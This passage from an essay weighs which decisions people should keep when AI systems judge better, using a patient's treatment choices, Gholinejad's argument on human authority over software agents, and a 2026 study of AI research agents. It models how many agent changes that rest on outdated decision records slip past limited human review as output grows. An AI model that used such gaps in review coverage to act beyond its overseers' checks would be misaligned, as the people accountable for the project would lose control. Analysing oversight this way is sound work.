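Both arrangements assume that each judgement should go to the better judge. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (October 2026), Gholinejad argues that people should keep some decisions even when they are the weaker judges. The owners of a software project have to answer for the costs, risks and obligations its decisions involve. An AI agent may predict the consequences better than any engineer without being entitled to make the decision. Gholinejad thinks the limits of human authority should not change as systems improve, and that only the effort of exercising that authority should fall. He presents this as opinion and reports no measured effect for the tool he built to apply his approach.

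The argument applies to the patient's case at least as well as it does to software. Even if a system correctly predicted that she would regret choosing the milder drug, she would still be entitled to choose it. But having the right to decide doesn't make a person's decision good, so this argument can't show that people are good at judging what matters.

In Gholinejad's approach, people review the project's recorded decisions, and automated checks compare each change with them. There are far fewer decisions than changes, but the records go out of date. He models the number of changes that rest on outdated records and still escape review as

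*r*[1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ](1 − *ρd*).

Here *r* is the number of changes, *k* is how many records each change relies on, *s* is the chance that a record is out of date, *ρ* is the share of changes people review and *d* is the chance that a review catches the problem. Suppose *k* is 5, *s* is 0.05, *d* is 0.8 and people can review 100 changes a week. If the system makes 100 changes in a week, on average between four and five that rely on an outdated record go uncaught. If it makes 1,000, people can review only a tenth, and about 208 go uncaught. These figures are only illustrative, and a change can be correct even if it relies on an outdated record.

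A patient's recorded wishes can also go out of date. She might say in March that she wants to live as long as possible, but by June care more about being at home. The more closely a system then followed the March record, the worse its advice would be.

People are less suited to deciding what is technically relevant. If experts had told AlphaGo which moves to consider, they might well have excluded move 37. In the 2026 study by Wen and colleagues, the agents succeeded in many research directions that the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers would have lost good results if they had allowed only the directions they believed in.

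People still helped in that study by giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction. These agents made faster progress and reached a higher PGR than agents that chose for themselves, which soon crowded into a few similar ideas. But in preliminary trials, agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps. Wen and colleagues suggest that the apparent need for good taste in research may partly be a need for variety. If so, people can help a system search more widely even when they can't tell which direction is best.

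The trial in the spring falls partly on each side of this division. Whether intensive chemotherapy would exclude the patient is a technical question, which the system is probably better placed to answer. It is for her to decide how much a place in the trial matters to her, but she can't do that until someone tells her the trial exists. A list of wishes she wrote at the start of her treatment wouldn't mention it, so the system would have to look beyond the list and tell her what it found.
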